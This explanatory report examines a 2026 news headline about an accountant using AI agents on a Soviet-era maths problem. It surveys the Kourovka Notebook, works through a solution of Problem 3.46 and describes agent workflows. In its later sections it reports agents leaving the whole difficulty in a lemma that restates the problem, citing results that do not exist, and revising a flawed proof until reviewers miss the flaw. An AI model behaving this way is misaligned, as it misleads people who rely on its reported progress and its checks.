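# The accountant who used AI agents to solve a Soviet-era mathematics problem (September 2026)

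## What was reported in September 2026

On 16 September 2026, CPA Practice Advisor, an American trade magazine for accountants and tax professionals, published *A CPA Used AI Agents to Solve a Soviet-Era Math Problem* (2026), contributed by Ritchie Sater. A CPA, or certified public accountant, is licensed to practise public accounting, including auditing, in the United States. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can plan, write and run code, read the results and try again without a person at each step. According to the summary line under the headline, AI now produces more technical work than experts can review, so every field will need a way to test such work at scale.

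Eight days earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, using computing power that likely cost millions of dollars. Amateurs had been settling lesser-known problems with public models all year. Liam Price, the subject of Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, settled one with a single prompt.

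The only available details of the accountant's result are in the headline and the summary line. They don't include the name or wording of the problem, the answer, the models and software used, how long the work took, what it cost, or who or what checked the result. No preprint (a paper posted before journal review), code, second news report or comment from a mathematician has surfaced. This absence is only weak evidence against the result, because a preprint would be easy to overlook without the accountant's name or the problem's, and many correct results in narrow fields draw no public reaction. Still, the claim's only source is an accounting magazine.

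### Whether Sater is the accountant

The headline's value as evidence depends a good deal on who wrote the article. If Sater is the accountant, the person who did the work also reported on it, and publication in the magazine adds very little support. If Sater is a reporter or an outside commentator, at least one other person looked at the result and thought it worth writing about, though that person probably couldn't referee it.

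The word "contributor" doesn't show whether a writer is an outsider or on staff. CPA Practice Advisor uses it both for outsiders such as Shahram Zarshenas, the chief executive of the software company Financial Cents, and for Jason Bramwell, its senior staff writer, whose byline is on *IRS Ups Tax Interest Rates for Q1 of 2027* (2026). The username on the post of Sater's article matches the name of the magazine's managing editor, which shows only that an editor put the page online. The article could be a first-person essay despite its third-person headline, because editors usually write headlines.

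The summary line is a better clue. It is an argument about what every field will need, which fits an outside contributor's opinion piece better than a staff news story. But it fits an accountant describing their own result about as well as a commentator describing someone else's.

Richie Sater, chief executive of the finance-software company 4Thought Technologies, has nearly the same name. He wrote in *Introduction*, a post in an online community, that he had led technology projects at the accounting firm EY. But the post contains nothing about a CPA licence or mathematics, his first name is spelled differently, and no source connects him with the magazine. Treating the two as one person would be a guess, so this report leaves the accountant unnamed and cautiously assumes that the article may be a self-report.

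### Open problems, proofs and counterexamples

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known published answer. Many open problems are yes-or-no questions about whether infinitely many objects all share a property. Proving that they do takes a chain of logical steps that covers every case, while a single object that lacks the property, called a counterexample, is enough to show that they don't. The Navier–Stokes problem is a question of this kind. According to Smithsonian Magazine, solving it means either proving that the equations always give smooth solutions or finding one specific situation where they don't, and OpenAI's agents found one, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out.

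Smaller problems show the difference more clearly. Ionin and Semidetnov (2026), in *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*, settled eight questions with the help of off-the-shelf AI tools, three with a yes and five with a no. Most came from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory that mathematicians in the Soviet Union began in 1965 and that its editors still update. (A group is a set whose elements combine by a rule, in the way that two symmetries of a shape, one after the other, make a third.)

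One of the yes answers concerns free metabelian groups, a family of infinite groups. Some elements of such a group are "primitive", meaning they can belong to a free basis, a set of independent generators for the whole group. The question asks whether a structure-preserving map from the group to itself must be reversible if it sends every primitive element to a primitive element. Mathematicians already knew that it must when the group has one or two generators, but the question covers any finite number. Ionin and Semidetnov encode the map as a matrix, which is invertible exactly when the map is reversible. They then suppose that the matrix is not invertible and use this to build a primitive element that the map sends to a non-primitive one. This contradicts the assumption that the map keeps primitive elements primitive, so the map must be reversible for any finite number of generators, which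 testing individual groups could not have proved.

One of the no answers concerned finite groups whose size is a power of a prime number. Every such group contains a derived subgroup, which captures how far the group is from being commutative, and a Frattini subgroup, which consists of the elements common to all its maximal subgroups. The question was whether the derived subgroup of one such group is always a copy of the Frattini subgroup of another. The counterexample is a group with 256 elements, listed in a standard catalogue of small groups. Its derived subgroup is a particular group of 32 elements, which the mathematicians van der Waall and de Nijs had already proved can never be a Frattini subgroup.

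Nobody has reported which kind of answer the accountant's problem had, and "Soviet-era" doesn't narrow the search much. The Kourovka Notebook is an obvious candidate for the source, and agents had been working on its problems well before September. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026), which appeared in July, contains solutions to eight of them, including one from the third issue in 1969. Aristotle, an agent that the company Harmonic built for formal reasoning, developed all eight solutions.

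But Soviet mathematicians left questions in many other places. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 research questions that stayed open into 2026 and have since been solved. Sixteen come from the Kourovka Notebook. Another is Vladimir Arnold's question of whether an algorithm can decide if a system at rest will stay close to rest after a small push. Nothing ties its solution to an accountant, although it dates from September 2026 and the key mathematics is credited to an AI system. The collection includes only a selection of the problems solved that year.

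The same collection does make the headline easier to believe. Yao and colleagues found that the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 questions, disclose AI assistance for another 36, and disclose none for the remaining 19. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review from August, counts 717 named open-problem records in papers that made substantive use of AI. By the middle of September, AI agents solving an old problem was ordinary news, and the unusual part was that an accountant had run them.

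### Asking a chatbot and running agents

Price simply gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open problem, and it returned a solution. The problem was one of many left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Some prominent people had failed to solve it, and the method seems to have been new for problems of its kind. Scientific American also reported experts' warnings that Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty and importance, and that many AI solutions to them have turned out to be less original than they first looked.

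A person using a chatbot has to check each reply for errors, run any program it suggests and report the results back. Agents do much of this themselves. On Left to Solve, a website that a French engineering student launched on 26 November 2026, participants connect a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which chooses a problem, works on it and submits its findings. By the following Monday, the site reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* cautions that some of these are valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, and that many of the rest come from an encyclopedia of number sequences and are far less prominent than the famous conjectures.

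Several agents can also divide the work. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who works on topology and group theory, took a Kourovka problem to a system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). The problem asks whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one of the defining relations makes the group infinite. After Lackenby typed in the statement, the system confirmed its meaning and started two lines of work, one to prove the claim and one to disprove it. It first returned a "proof" that it had marked as incorrect because a reviewer agent had found a flaw. During a back-and-forth discussion with the reviewer agents, one of them spotted a method that could prove the claim. The answer turned out to be yes, and *AI co-mathematician* describes the exchange between Lackenby and the system as crucial to reaching it.

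*Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) refutes a decades-old claim about functions pieced together from polynomials. Its counterexample came from a more elaborate setup, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models ran inside software built around Codex and Claude Code, with files that persisted between sessions. An orchestrator, an agent that manages other agents, assigned proof searches, counterexample searches and reviews in parallel and decided when to change direction. Some audits ran in a fresh context, so the reviewing model did not start from the earlier conversation. People gave high-level guidance about which targets mattered mathematically. The decisive criterion for the counterexample came out of an attempt to prove a related positive result.

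Either arrangement would fit the words "used AI agents", as would a single coding agent on an ordinary subscription, left to run overnight. The missing details about time and money matter because the public record doesn't show whether the work took a few hours of the accountant's attention or many months.

It is also compatible with very different amounts of mathematical knowledge. Lackenby concluded that the co-mathematician system "works best when the user is familiar with the area", and asked why he would have it solve a problem he had no idea about. Ionin and Semidetnov used tools that anyone could buy, Codex with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Desktop with Opus 5, but they are mathematicians and checked every argument and computation themselves. A CPA may well have a mathematics degree too. If this one does not, someone or something else had to check the work, and nobody has reported who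 or what did.

The details also matter because an agent with a browser can easily return somebody else's answer. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents a fixed budget and a set of 50 problems, 40 of which already had solutions. Without access to the web or to stored documents, the agents solved between zero and seven of the 40. With live web access the best result rose to 27, nearly always because the agent had fetched the published solution, and no agent settled a still-open problem without a published solution to fetch. The test is weak evidence of what a patient person can get out of agents over weeks, since the budget was fixed and the agents often gave up before they had used their time. Still, if an accountant gives an old question to an agent with web access and receives a correct proof, the agent may have fetched a published proof rather than solved an open problem.

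## Finding out what an old problem asks and whether it is still open

Work on an old problem starts with finding its exact wording, learning what the terms mean and checking whether a later paper contains the answer. Nobody else can repeat these steps for the accountant's problem without its wording. Sater's article has an estimated reading time of four minutes, which is long enough to state a problem and describe a small counterexample but too short for most proofs.

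Problem 3.46 of the Kourovka Notebook can show what the work involves, although no source connects it with the accountant. It is a Soviet question from 1969 with a yes-or-no answer. Harmonic's agent, Aristotle, solved it in 2026, and the solution is short enough to follow from start to finish.

### How Soviet mathematicians shared open questions

The Kourovka Notebook began in February 1965 at the first all-Soviet symposium on group theory, held in Kourovka, a small village near Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). At the symposium's "Problem Day", M. I. Kargapolov proposed that the group theorists publish a collection of unsolved problems, and the first issue came out the same year. According to *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014), an online version that the editors have revised many times since, a new issue appears every two to four years. Each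 issue adds new problems and repeats the old ones, with brief comments on those that have been solved. More than 500 authors from all over the world have contributed.

Most entries are a sentence or two long, followed by the name of the person who sent them in. They rarely explain why the question matters or where it came from. Often it came from a paper whose author couldn't settle some point. Bergman (2019), for example, looked through his past papers for group-theory questions and gathered them for the next edition in *Some questions for possible submission to the next Kourovka notebook*. When an entry comes from an earlier paper, that paper is the best guide to what its author meant.

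The Sverdlovsk notebook, a collection like the Kourovka Notebook, contained a question about semigroups, which resemble groups except that their elements need not have inverses. A semigroup is "nil" if every element becomes zero when multiplied by itself often enough. The question was whether an infinite nil semigroup can be completely described by finitely many generators and equations. According to a researcher's profile on Math-Net.Ru, a Russian mathematics portal, the researcher and a student, I. A. Ivanov-Pogodaev, constructed such a semigroup, in which the ninth power of every element is zero.

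### Dating a problem by its number

The part of a Kourovka number before the point is the issue in which the problem first appeared, and the part after it is the problem's place in that issue. Problem 3.46, for example, first appeared in the third issue, in 1969. The first eleven issues came out between 1965 and 1990, and the twelfth in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so Soviet-era problems have numbers starting with 11 or less.

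News reports sometimes get a problem's age wrong. According to the technology site PixelMind AI, the question about finite groups that Marc Lackenby took to the AI co-mathematician is number 21.10. That number places it in the notebook's twenty-first issue, which appeared in early 2026. Yet the headline of Machine Herald's *Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician Scores 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) describes it as a 60-year-old problem. The notebook is about 60 years old, so the article, whose byline names the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably confuses the age of the collection with the age of the question. "Soviet-era" in the headline about the accountant could be the same mistake, if the problem came from a collection that began in the Soviet Union and kept growing afterwards.

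A question can also be older than its number suggests, since the number gives only the latest date at which the question could have arisen. Problem 18.50 appeared in the 2014 issue, but its proposer, S. Kohl, had already asked it on the website MathOverflow in March 2013. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* traces Problem 21.147, new in the 2026 issue, to a 2009 list of questions about ordered groups. Several entries in the first issue credit the question to A. I. Mal'cev, although someone else submitted it.

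### What Problem 3.46 asks

In Problem 3.46, as Khukhro and Mazurov print it, B. I. Plotkin asks whether there is a group "having more than one, but finitely many maximal locally soluble normal subgroups". *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* gives the same wording, apart from a comma. A group theorist can understand the question as written, but anyone else has to work through it word by word.

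A group is soluble if taking the derived subgroup repeatedly leaves only the identity after finitely many steps. The derived subgroup is generated by all the commutators [x, y] = xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, where x and y are elements of the group. A commutator equals the identity exactly when xy = yx. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a soluble group. The first step leaves the three rotations (counting the one that moves nothing), and since these rotations commute, the second step leaves only the identity. The group of 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron is not soluble, because every step gives back all 60.

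A group is "locally soluble" if every finite set of its elements generates a soluble subgroup. For finite groups this is the same as being soluble, but an infinite group can be locally soluble without being soluble. One example uses square matrices with 1s on the diagonal, 0s below it and integers above it. The matrices of each size form a soluble group, though larger sizes need more rounds. The elements of the example are infinite lists with one matrix of each size, all but finitely many of them identity matrices. Any finite set of these lists has non-identity matrices only up to some largest size, so it generates a soluble subgroup. The group of all such lists isn't soluble, because no fixed number of rounds is enough for every size.

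A subgroup N is "normal" if gxg⁻¹ belongs to N whenever x does, for every g in the whole group. Turning x into gxg⁻¹ is called conjugation by g. The rotations of the triangle form a normal subgroup. The identity and a single reflection form a subgroup that is not normal, because conjugating the reflection by a rotation turns it into a different reflection.

Finally, a locally soluble normal subgroup is "maximal" if no larger locally soluble normal subgroup contains it. It need not contain all the others, so a group could have several. The triangle's symmetry group has only one, which is the whole group. The icosahedron's rotation group also has only one, the identity alone, because its only other normal subgroup is the whole group.

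Every group has at least one maximal locally soluble normal subgroup. A finite group has exactly one, because the product of two soluble normal subgroups is again soluble, so the product of all of them is the largest. Plotkin had asked in a survey whether the same is true of locally soluble normal subgroups of infinite groups. In 1965 Baumslag, Kovács and Neumann showed that it is not, by publishing a group that is the product of two locally soluble normal subgroups but is not locally soluble itself. Their group has infinitely many maximal locally soluble normal subgroups. Plotkin then asked whether the number is always either one or infinite. This question became Problem 3.46, and a group with exactly two would settle it.

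### A group with exactly two

The construction in *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* starts from the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. It then uses infinite matrices with one row and one column for each grid point, 1s on the diagonal, and finitely many other non-zero entries, all whole numbers. An entry in row p and column q can be pictured as a numbered arrow from p to q. Multiplying two matrices joins an arrow from p to r in the first with an arrow from r to q in the second, which contributes to an arrow from p to q in the product.

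The construction uses two families of these matrices. Every arrow points up and to the right in the first family, and down and to the right in the second. Two up-right arrows join into another up-right arrow, so the product of two matrices in the first family is also in that family. Their inverses are too, so the family is a group. The second family is a group for the same reasons. K is the group of pairs with one matrix from each family.

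The next ingredient is a shift of the grid, which slides every arrow a steps to the right and b steps up. An element of the final group G is a triple (k, a, b), where k belongs to K and a and b are whole numbers. Two triples multiply by the rule

(k₁, a₁, b₁)(k₂, a₂, b₂) = (k₁k₂′, a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂),

where k₂′ is k₂ after a shift by (a₁, b₁). Let M₁ be the set of triples with b = 0, which shift only sideways, and M₂ the set with a = 0, which shift only up or down. Both are normal subgroups, since conjugation changes neither a nor b, and neither contains the other.

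To see that M₁ is locally soluble, take finitely many of its elements. Their arrows start and end at only finitely many heights. Sideways shifts don't change heights, and joining arrows produces no new ones, so every arrow in the subgroup these elements generate stays within the same heights. Let D be the distance between the highest and the lowest. Leaving the shifts aside, consider the matrices in this subgroup. Each up-right arrow climbs at least one step. A commutator of two such matrices contains only arrows that come from joining, so the minimum climb at least doubles with each round of commutators, and after i rounds every arrow climbs at least 2ⁱ steps. No arrow can climb more than D, so if D is 5, none are left after three rounds. The down-right arrows disappear in the same way. Sideways shifts commute with one another, so putting them back adds only one more round, and the subgroup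 is soluble. The argument for M₂ is the same, with horizontal positions in place of heights.

The last step is to rule out any others. Suppose a normal subgroup N lies inside neither M₁ nor M₂. Then N contains an element with a ≠ 0 and an element with b ≠ 0, and some combination of the two is an element g with a and b both non-zero, so its shift is diagonal. After replacing g by its inverse if necessary, the shift goes up-right or down-right. The construction needs two families so that K contains arrows in both directions.

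Repeating the shift from the origin gives a line of points P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Write e(m, n) for the matrix whose only arrow runs from Pₘ to Pₙ and has the number 1 on it. Two rules hold far enough along the line, beyond the arrows in g itself:

- Conjugation by g turns e(m, n) into e(m+1, n+1).
- The commutator of e(m, r) and e(r, n) is e(m, n), for m < r < n.

Because N is normal, it contains the commutator of g with any element of G. A short calculation from the two rules shows that N therefore contains an arrow of length two, e(m, m+2). Conjugating this arrow twice by g gives e(m+2, m+4), and the commutator of the two arrows is e(m, m+4), which has length four and remains after the first round. An arrow of length eight remains after the second round, and the length doubles with each later round. So g and e(m, m+2) generate a subgroup that isn't soluble, and N can't be locally soluble.

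The doubling soon stops in M₁, but it continues forever along a diagonal. Every locally soluble normal subgroup of G must therefore lie inside M₁ or M₂, so these are the only two maximal ones, and the answer to Plotkin's question is yes.

### What to check before starting

The first step is to find the latest version of the list. In the twentieth issue (2022), Problem 3.46 has no comment and lacks the asterisk that the editors put beside solved problems. Someone who consulted that issue in July 2026 would have thought the problem was still open, although the notebook's website had a solution note dated 17 June. The editors also update the online text between issues. For example, the copy of the twentieth issue that has no comment on Problem 3.46 includes a 2024 answer to Problem 2.48.

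An entry without an asterisk can still be partly settled. Problem 2.45(b) is a conjecture of Philip Hall with two claims, that a certain subgroup is finite and that its size divides a power of a given number. According to the editors' comment, examples published in 1983 refute the second claim, while the first remains open. An agent that disproved the conjecture by refuting the second claim would only repeat a known result. A problem missing from the main list may have moved to the archive of solved problems. The editors also removed a few problems at the request of whoever posed them, because the problem was ill-conceived or later mathematics had made it pointless.

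Soviet journals published progress reports, which are a quick way to find early answers. *The group theory problems of the Kourovka Notebook* (Merzlyakov, 1982) covers progress between the sixth and seventh symposia. *Solved problems in the Kourovka Notebook* (Mazurov, 1991), published just before the Soviet Union ended, surveys solutions. Both exist in English translation.

Later papers can be useful even when they don't fully answer the problem. Problem 17.39 concerns certain subgroups of a finite soluble group, called system normalisers. The intersection of all of them is the hypercentre, and the question is whether some fixed number of system normalisers is always enough to produce it. In 2018 Ballester-Bolinches and three co-authors proved that four are enough if the group's Frattini subgroup is trivial. A counterexample therefore had to have a non-trivial Frattini subgroup. Gong, Lu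 and colleagues (2026), in *On Intersections of System Normalizers*, found one with help from an AI assistant. They built groups that need arbitrarily many system normalisers, even when the Frattini subgroup has only three elements.

A partial result can also be mistaken for a complete one. Ionin and Semidetnov's question about maps that keep primitive elements primitive, Problem 14.85, already had a positive answer for any finite number of generators, but only under the stronger assumption that the map preserves every set of elements that extends to a free basis, rather than just single elements. Ionin and Semidetnov had the model look for both a proof and a counterexample, then checked the problem's exact status and assumptions in the literature before asking the model for a self-contained proof.

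A search for the notebook's exact words will miss much of the relevant work. Khukhro and Mazurov write "soluble", while Gong and colleagues write "solvable" for the same property. The title of the 1965 paper behind Problem 3.46, *On Products of Normal Subgroups*, mentions neither solubility nor maximal subgroups. To find it, a searcher has to know that a group has only one maximal locally soluble normal subgroup exactly when the product of any two locally soluble normal subgroups is also locally soluble. The question in Problem 14.85 also appears in a separate online list under the label M0. Even a thorough search can miss work in progress. After Aristotle solved Problem 21.24, about graphs that record which elements of a group are powers of others, the proposers replied that someone named Rundström had solved it independently. The notebook now credits both solutions.

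### When the wording differs from the question

A correct answer to a problem as printed can still miss what the people who posed it wanted to know. Problem 21.147 asks about subgroups of groups that admit a certain kind of ordering. Aristotle first found a counterexample among commutative groups, where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The people who posed the problem explained that they already knew this example and had meant to ask about non-commutative groups. The counterexample was easy to adapt, because the commutative group could be placed inside a non-commutative one.

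The outcome was different for Problem 21.149, which asked whether Dlab groups, a family of ordered groups, have order-preserving symmetries that don't come from conjugation by one of the group's own elements. Aristotle found that they do, and one of the people who posed the problem agreed that the solution was correct. But he had meant to exclude conjugation by elements of a larger Dlab group as well. That stronger question is still open, and the notebook's wording now reflects it. Announcing that the problem was solved before hearing from him would have been a mistake, because the solution answered only the question as printed.

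The wording of Problem 3.46 is slightly ambiguous. "Maximal locally soluble normal subgroup" could mean a subgroup that is maximal among the locally soluble normal ones, which is the definition in *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*. It could also mean a normal subgroup that no larger locally soluble subgroup contains, normal or not. G has exactly two such subgroups under either reading. Any larger subgroup of G that contains M₁ also contains all of K, and since shifts commute, every subgroup that contains K is normal. The argument above then shows that the larger subgroup isn't locally soluble, and the same goes for M₂. When a problem is ambiguous, the safest course is to write down each plausible reading, check whether the answer depends on it, and ask the author if it does.

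### Why a question can stay open for decades

A problem's age doesn't show how much experts have tried to solve it, although "Soviet-era" makes it sound as if generations of them had failed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) contrasts the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that resisted many attempts to settle it until November 2026, with ten Erdős problems that he calls obscure, whose solution OpenAI announced in October 2025. Old lists contain both kinds of problem.

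Problem 3.46 seems to have been neglected. In the twentieth issue, 53 years after the problem first appeared, the editors reported no partial results for it, while the next entry, Problem 3.47, had two by 1970. People may have tried Problem 3.46 and made no progress, but the solution makes that less likely because it takes about two pages and uses matrices, shifts and commutators, all of which group theorists had in 1969.

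Problem 16.11, about derived and Frattini subgroups, entered the notebook in 2006. The theorem behind Ionin and Semidetnov's counterexample dates from 1995, so the hardest part of the answer was in print eleven years earlier. They write that several of their eight solutions needed only a finite computer search, the right reference or a short argument.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may also spend less time on a problem once it is known as hard, which makes the difficulty partly self-fulfilling. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Obscure problems get little attention because few people come across them. Even on a website devoted to Erdős problems, comments were mostly sporadic, and a problem might attract only one, according to Quanta Magazine.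 One of the most active commenters was Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics. He later co-wrote the paper that solved Problem 3.46.

These examples don't show that most old problems are easy, because they are all problems that someone solved, and the team behind Aristotle's solutions deliberately avoided famous ones. A two-page proof can be very hard to find. Some entries stay on the list because no result could clearly settle them. Problem 1.46, for instance, asks what conditions ensure that a certain subgroup has a certain property, and a new theorem can always add another condition.

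For someone choosing a problem, the record of earlier attempts is more useful than the date it was posed. If a yes-or-no question has no partial results, no one may have seriously tried to answer it. A long series of partial results that all stop at the same obstacle shows that people have tried hard, and an agent will have to get past that obstacle too.

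## Running AI agents on an open problem

The quickest way to use an agent on an open problem is to paste in the statement and ask for a solution. Ionin and Semidetnov started that way on three of their eight problems, including the one about derived and Frattini subgroups, and remarked that "sometimes the stupidest method works".

People who have solved several problems with agents describe a procedure with many steps. They state the problem precisely, look for a proof and a counterexample separately, search the literature, test small cases by computer, and split the argument into lemmas (intermediate results). They then have other agents look for errors in the draft, and either revise it or stop. Nobody has reported which of these steps the accountant took. Nearly all the documented cases come from trained mathematicians, and each step may have depended on their training.

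### Stating the problem

Harmonic's team steered Aristotle away from famous problems and favoured questions that a construction or a counterexample might settle, because Aristotle was good at finding those. Aristotle works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so the team also looked for problems whose terms were already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, or close to it. Stating a problem that needs a lot of missing theory takes a lot of work, even if the mathematics turns out to be easy.

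They then had Aristotle translate the definitions into Lean, and then the question itself. According to *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*, most of the Lean statements needed little editing. The wrong ones usually involved a term with several possible definitions. Aristotle either picked one the proposer hadn't meant or mixed features of several.

Someone with no training in group theory would struggle to notice such a mistake, because the result looks like a good definition. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), a team at Google DeepMind had a model translate 492 open conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, into Lean. Before trying a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. A non-specialist could adapt this safeguard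 to a group-theory problem by asking the agent whether several familiar groups satisfy the definition and comparing its answers with a textbook.

Soviet sources can require extra work. Plotkin, who posed Problem 3.46, asked a question in 1977 about ways of representing certain groups by linear maps, and it reappeared in a Russian-language book in 1983. Ionin and Semidetnov gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol the book and a machine-readable transcription, and asked it to reconstruct the problem, resolve the ambiguous terms and restate everything in modern English. They then asked for a solution, compared it with the original assumptions, and asked for separate justifications of individual steps. The answer to Plotkin's question was yes.

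An accountant could have written all of those prompts. The comparison with the original assumptions is harder to delegate to an agent, because one that has misread the book may well misread it the same way again. A new session with a different model would be a better check, but not as good as a person who knows the subject.

### Looking for a proof and a counterexample

Asking agents only for a proof of an open conjecture wastes the whole run if the conjecture is false, so it makes sense to have them look for a disproof too. The two searches work better in separate contexts. Liu, a Stanford mathematician who helped build several agent systems, warns in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that a model with several lines of work in one context loses track of which one it is pursuing.

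Calculating small cases is a quick way to test which answer is more likely, and it sometimes shows that the question itself needs correcting. Gergely Bérczi, another early user of the system Lackenby used, gave it some conjectures about a sequence of coefficients. *AI co-mathematician* describes how a coding agent first calculated as many cases as it could in a few minutes. One conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2 but seemed to hold for larger n. The results also ruled out the agent's original strategy, so it looked for a new proof of the corrected claim.

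Ionin and Semidetnov wanted an eighth solution, partly to round off the total, so they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to find one more problem in the Kourovka Notebook and left it to work overnight. It refuted Problem 17.32 within about two hours. A counterexample can be short enough for a patient amateur to check.

That problem concerns free groups. The free group on x and y consists of all strings of x, y and their inverses, where the only rule is that an element cancels its inverse. An automorphism φ is a reversible map from the group to itself that respects multiplication. With two generators, the question is whether, if an element w together with φ(w) and φ(φ(w)) generates the whole group, w and φ(w) must already generate it. The corresponding claim is true for grids of whole-number points.

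The counterexample takes w = xy and lets φ replace x by yx and y by x. Then

φ(w) = yx·x = yx²

φ(φ(w)) = x·yx·yx = (xy)(xy)x = w²x.

Multiplying the last element on the left by w⁻² gives x, and then y = x⁻¹w, so the three elements generate the whole group. The first two alone don't, as a map to the symmetries of an equilateral triangle shows. The map sends x to a rotation r by a third of a turn and y to a reflection s, so w goes to rs and φ(w) goes to sr². These are the same reflection, because sr² = sr⁻¹ = rs. Everything that w and φ(w) generate therefore goes to that reflection or to the identity, whereas x and y together give all six symmetries of the triangle.

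Problems with answers like this are the best targets for someone without training, and the agent can help find them. Ionin and Semidetnov also gave the model their solution to Problem 14.85 and asked which other open problems the same method might solve. The model surveyed many candidates, picked Problem 19.94 and constructed a counterexample.

A literature search can be useful even after the agent has an answer. On a question about which formulas can define a group operation, Claude Opus 5 first produced a long, self-contained proof. Ionin and Semidetnov then asked for a literature search, which found a theorem Hanna Neumann published in 1961 and led to a much shorter proof. A short proof matters even more to an outsider, who has to persuade a busy stranger to read it. But too much searching may keep an agent from developing its own ideas. Rethlas, one of the systems Liu describes, blocks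 searches in every other round so that the model alternates between working independently and drawing on published work.

### Splitting the argument into lemmas

Aristotle tended to give up on open problems. The team got around this by asking it for an outline or one difficult step, or by reformulating the question so that Aristotle couldn't recognise it as open.

Problem 21.8, for example, concerns operations that swap whole numbers according to their remainders. One such swap exchanges the numbers that leave remainder 0 on division by 3 with those that leave remainder 1, so 0 trades places with 1, 3 with 4, and so on. The problem is to determine which group these swaps generate when the divisors go up to some limit. If the limit is 4, the pattern of every swap repeats every 12 numbers, because 12 is the smallest positive number that 2, 3 and 4 all divide.

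Aristotle quickly found how to turn each swap into a rearrangement of a finite set, and proved that different elements of the group always give different rearrangements. It then only had to show that the swaps generate every rearrangement of that set. This was still the hard part, but it looked less like an open problem, and Aristotle tried various strategies more readily.

The DeepMind agent split up Erdős Problem 125 by itself. In this problem, A is the set of whole numbers that have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B is the set of those that have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether the share of numbers up to N that are sums of a member of A and a member of B stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

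The agent guessed that it doesn't and wrote an outline with several unproved lemmas. It passed the lemmas to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves statements in Lean. AlphaProof proved all but one, which contained the main difficulty. The agent replaced that lemma with three simpler ones, all of which AlphaProof proved. The first shows that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together, the second shows that the sums leave a gap near such a pair, and the third gives the conclusion about the share.

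The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 give a small example of the gap. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so sums of members below these limits are at most 121 + 85 = 206. Any sum that uses a larger member is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The full proof uses induction to rule out many more numbers as sums.

Splitting a problem into lemmas can also hide a lack of progress. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best drafts for a sample of problems that their agent had failed to solve. The agent had often left the whole difficulty in one lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even when explicitly told not to. In several other drafts, it relied on supposedly established results that did not exist.

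A layperson can manage an agent by asking for an outline or a smaller step, since neither request takes special knowledge. Lean also shows which lemmas are unproved, because each gap has a visible placeholder. But a layperson can't easily judge how much work a gap represents. When an agent reports "one lemma left", that lemma may be a minor step or nearly the whole problem.

### Having other agents attack the draft

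Rethlas uses separate agents to write and review a proof because, Liu explains, models tend to accept their own proofs as correct, as human authors do. The writing agent keeps notes from round to round, including a record of failed approaches. The reviewing agent checks each draft in a fresh context, with access to only the draft and the references, and lists critical errors and gaps. The cycle ends when a review finds neither.

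On one problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped develop these systems and selected the comparisons, so this result is evidence that a separate referee can help, but not of how often it does.

The flawed proof that Lackenby received was repairable. The agents that produced it had begun by searching for descriptions of groups that lacked the property in Problem 21.10, and they found two. These didn't refute the claim, because the same group can have another description that does have the property. The agents switched to a proof only when a reviewer suggested one.

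When Lackenby read the draft, he saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". The reviewer's criticism made him realise that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof. He generalised the result, added examples and asked for a final review, which found two minor issues.

Someone without his knowledge could have sent the reviewer's objection back and asked for a repair, and that might have worked. But they would have had no particular reason to spend more time on this draft than on any other failed proof.

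More reviewing doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AI co-mathematician* describes a rare failure in which an agent keeps revising a flawed argument until the reviewers can no longer detect the flaw. In another, the agent and the reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Liu also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number-theory proof over 12 rounds, before a specialised checking agent found one. A clean report from a reviewer agent is therefore only modest evidence that a proof is correct.

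### Deciding when to stop

Many agents stop far too early unless prompted to continue. Yao and colleagues allowed three hours for each attempt at their 40 recently settled problems, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes. In a second set of runs, whenever an agent stopped, the software resumed the session and told the agent how much time remained. Without web access, GPT-6.1-sol solved seven problems in these runs instead of two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four instead of none.

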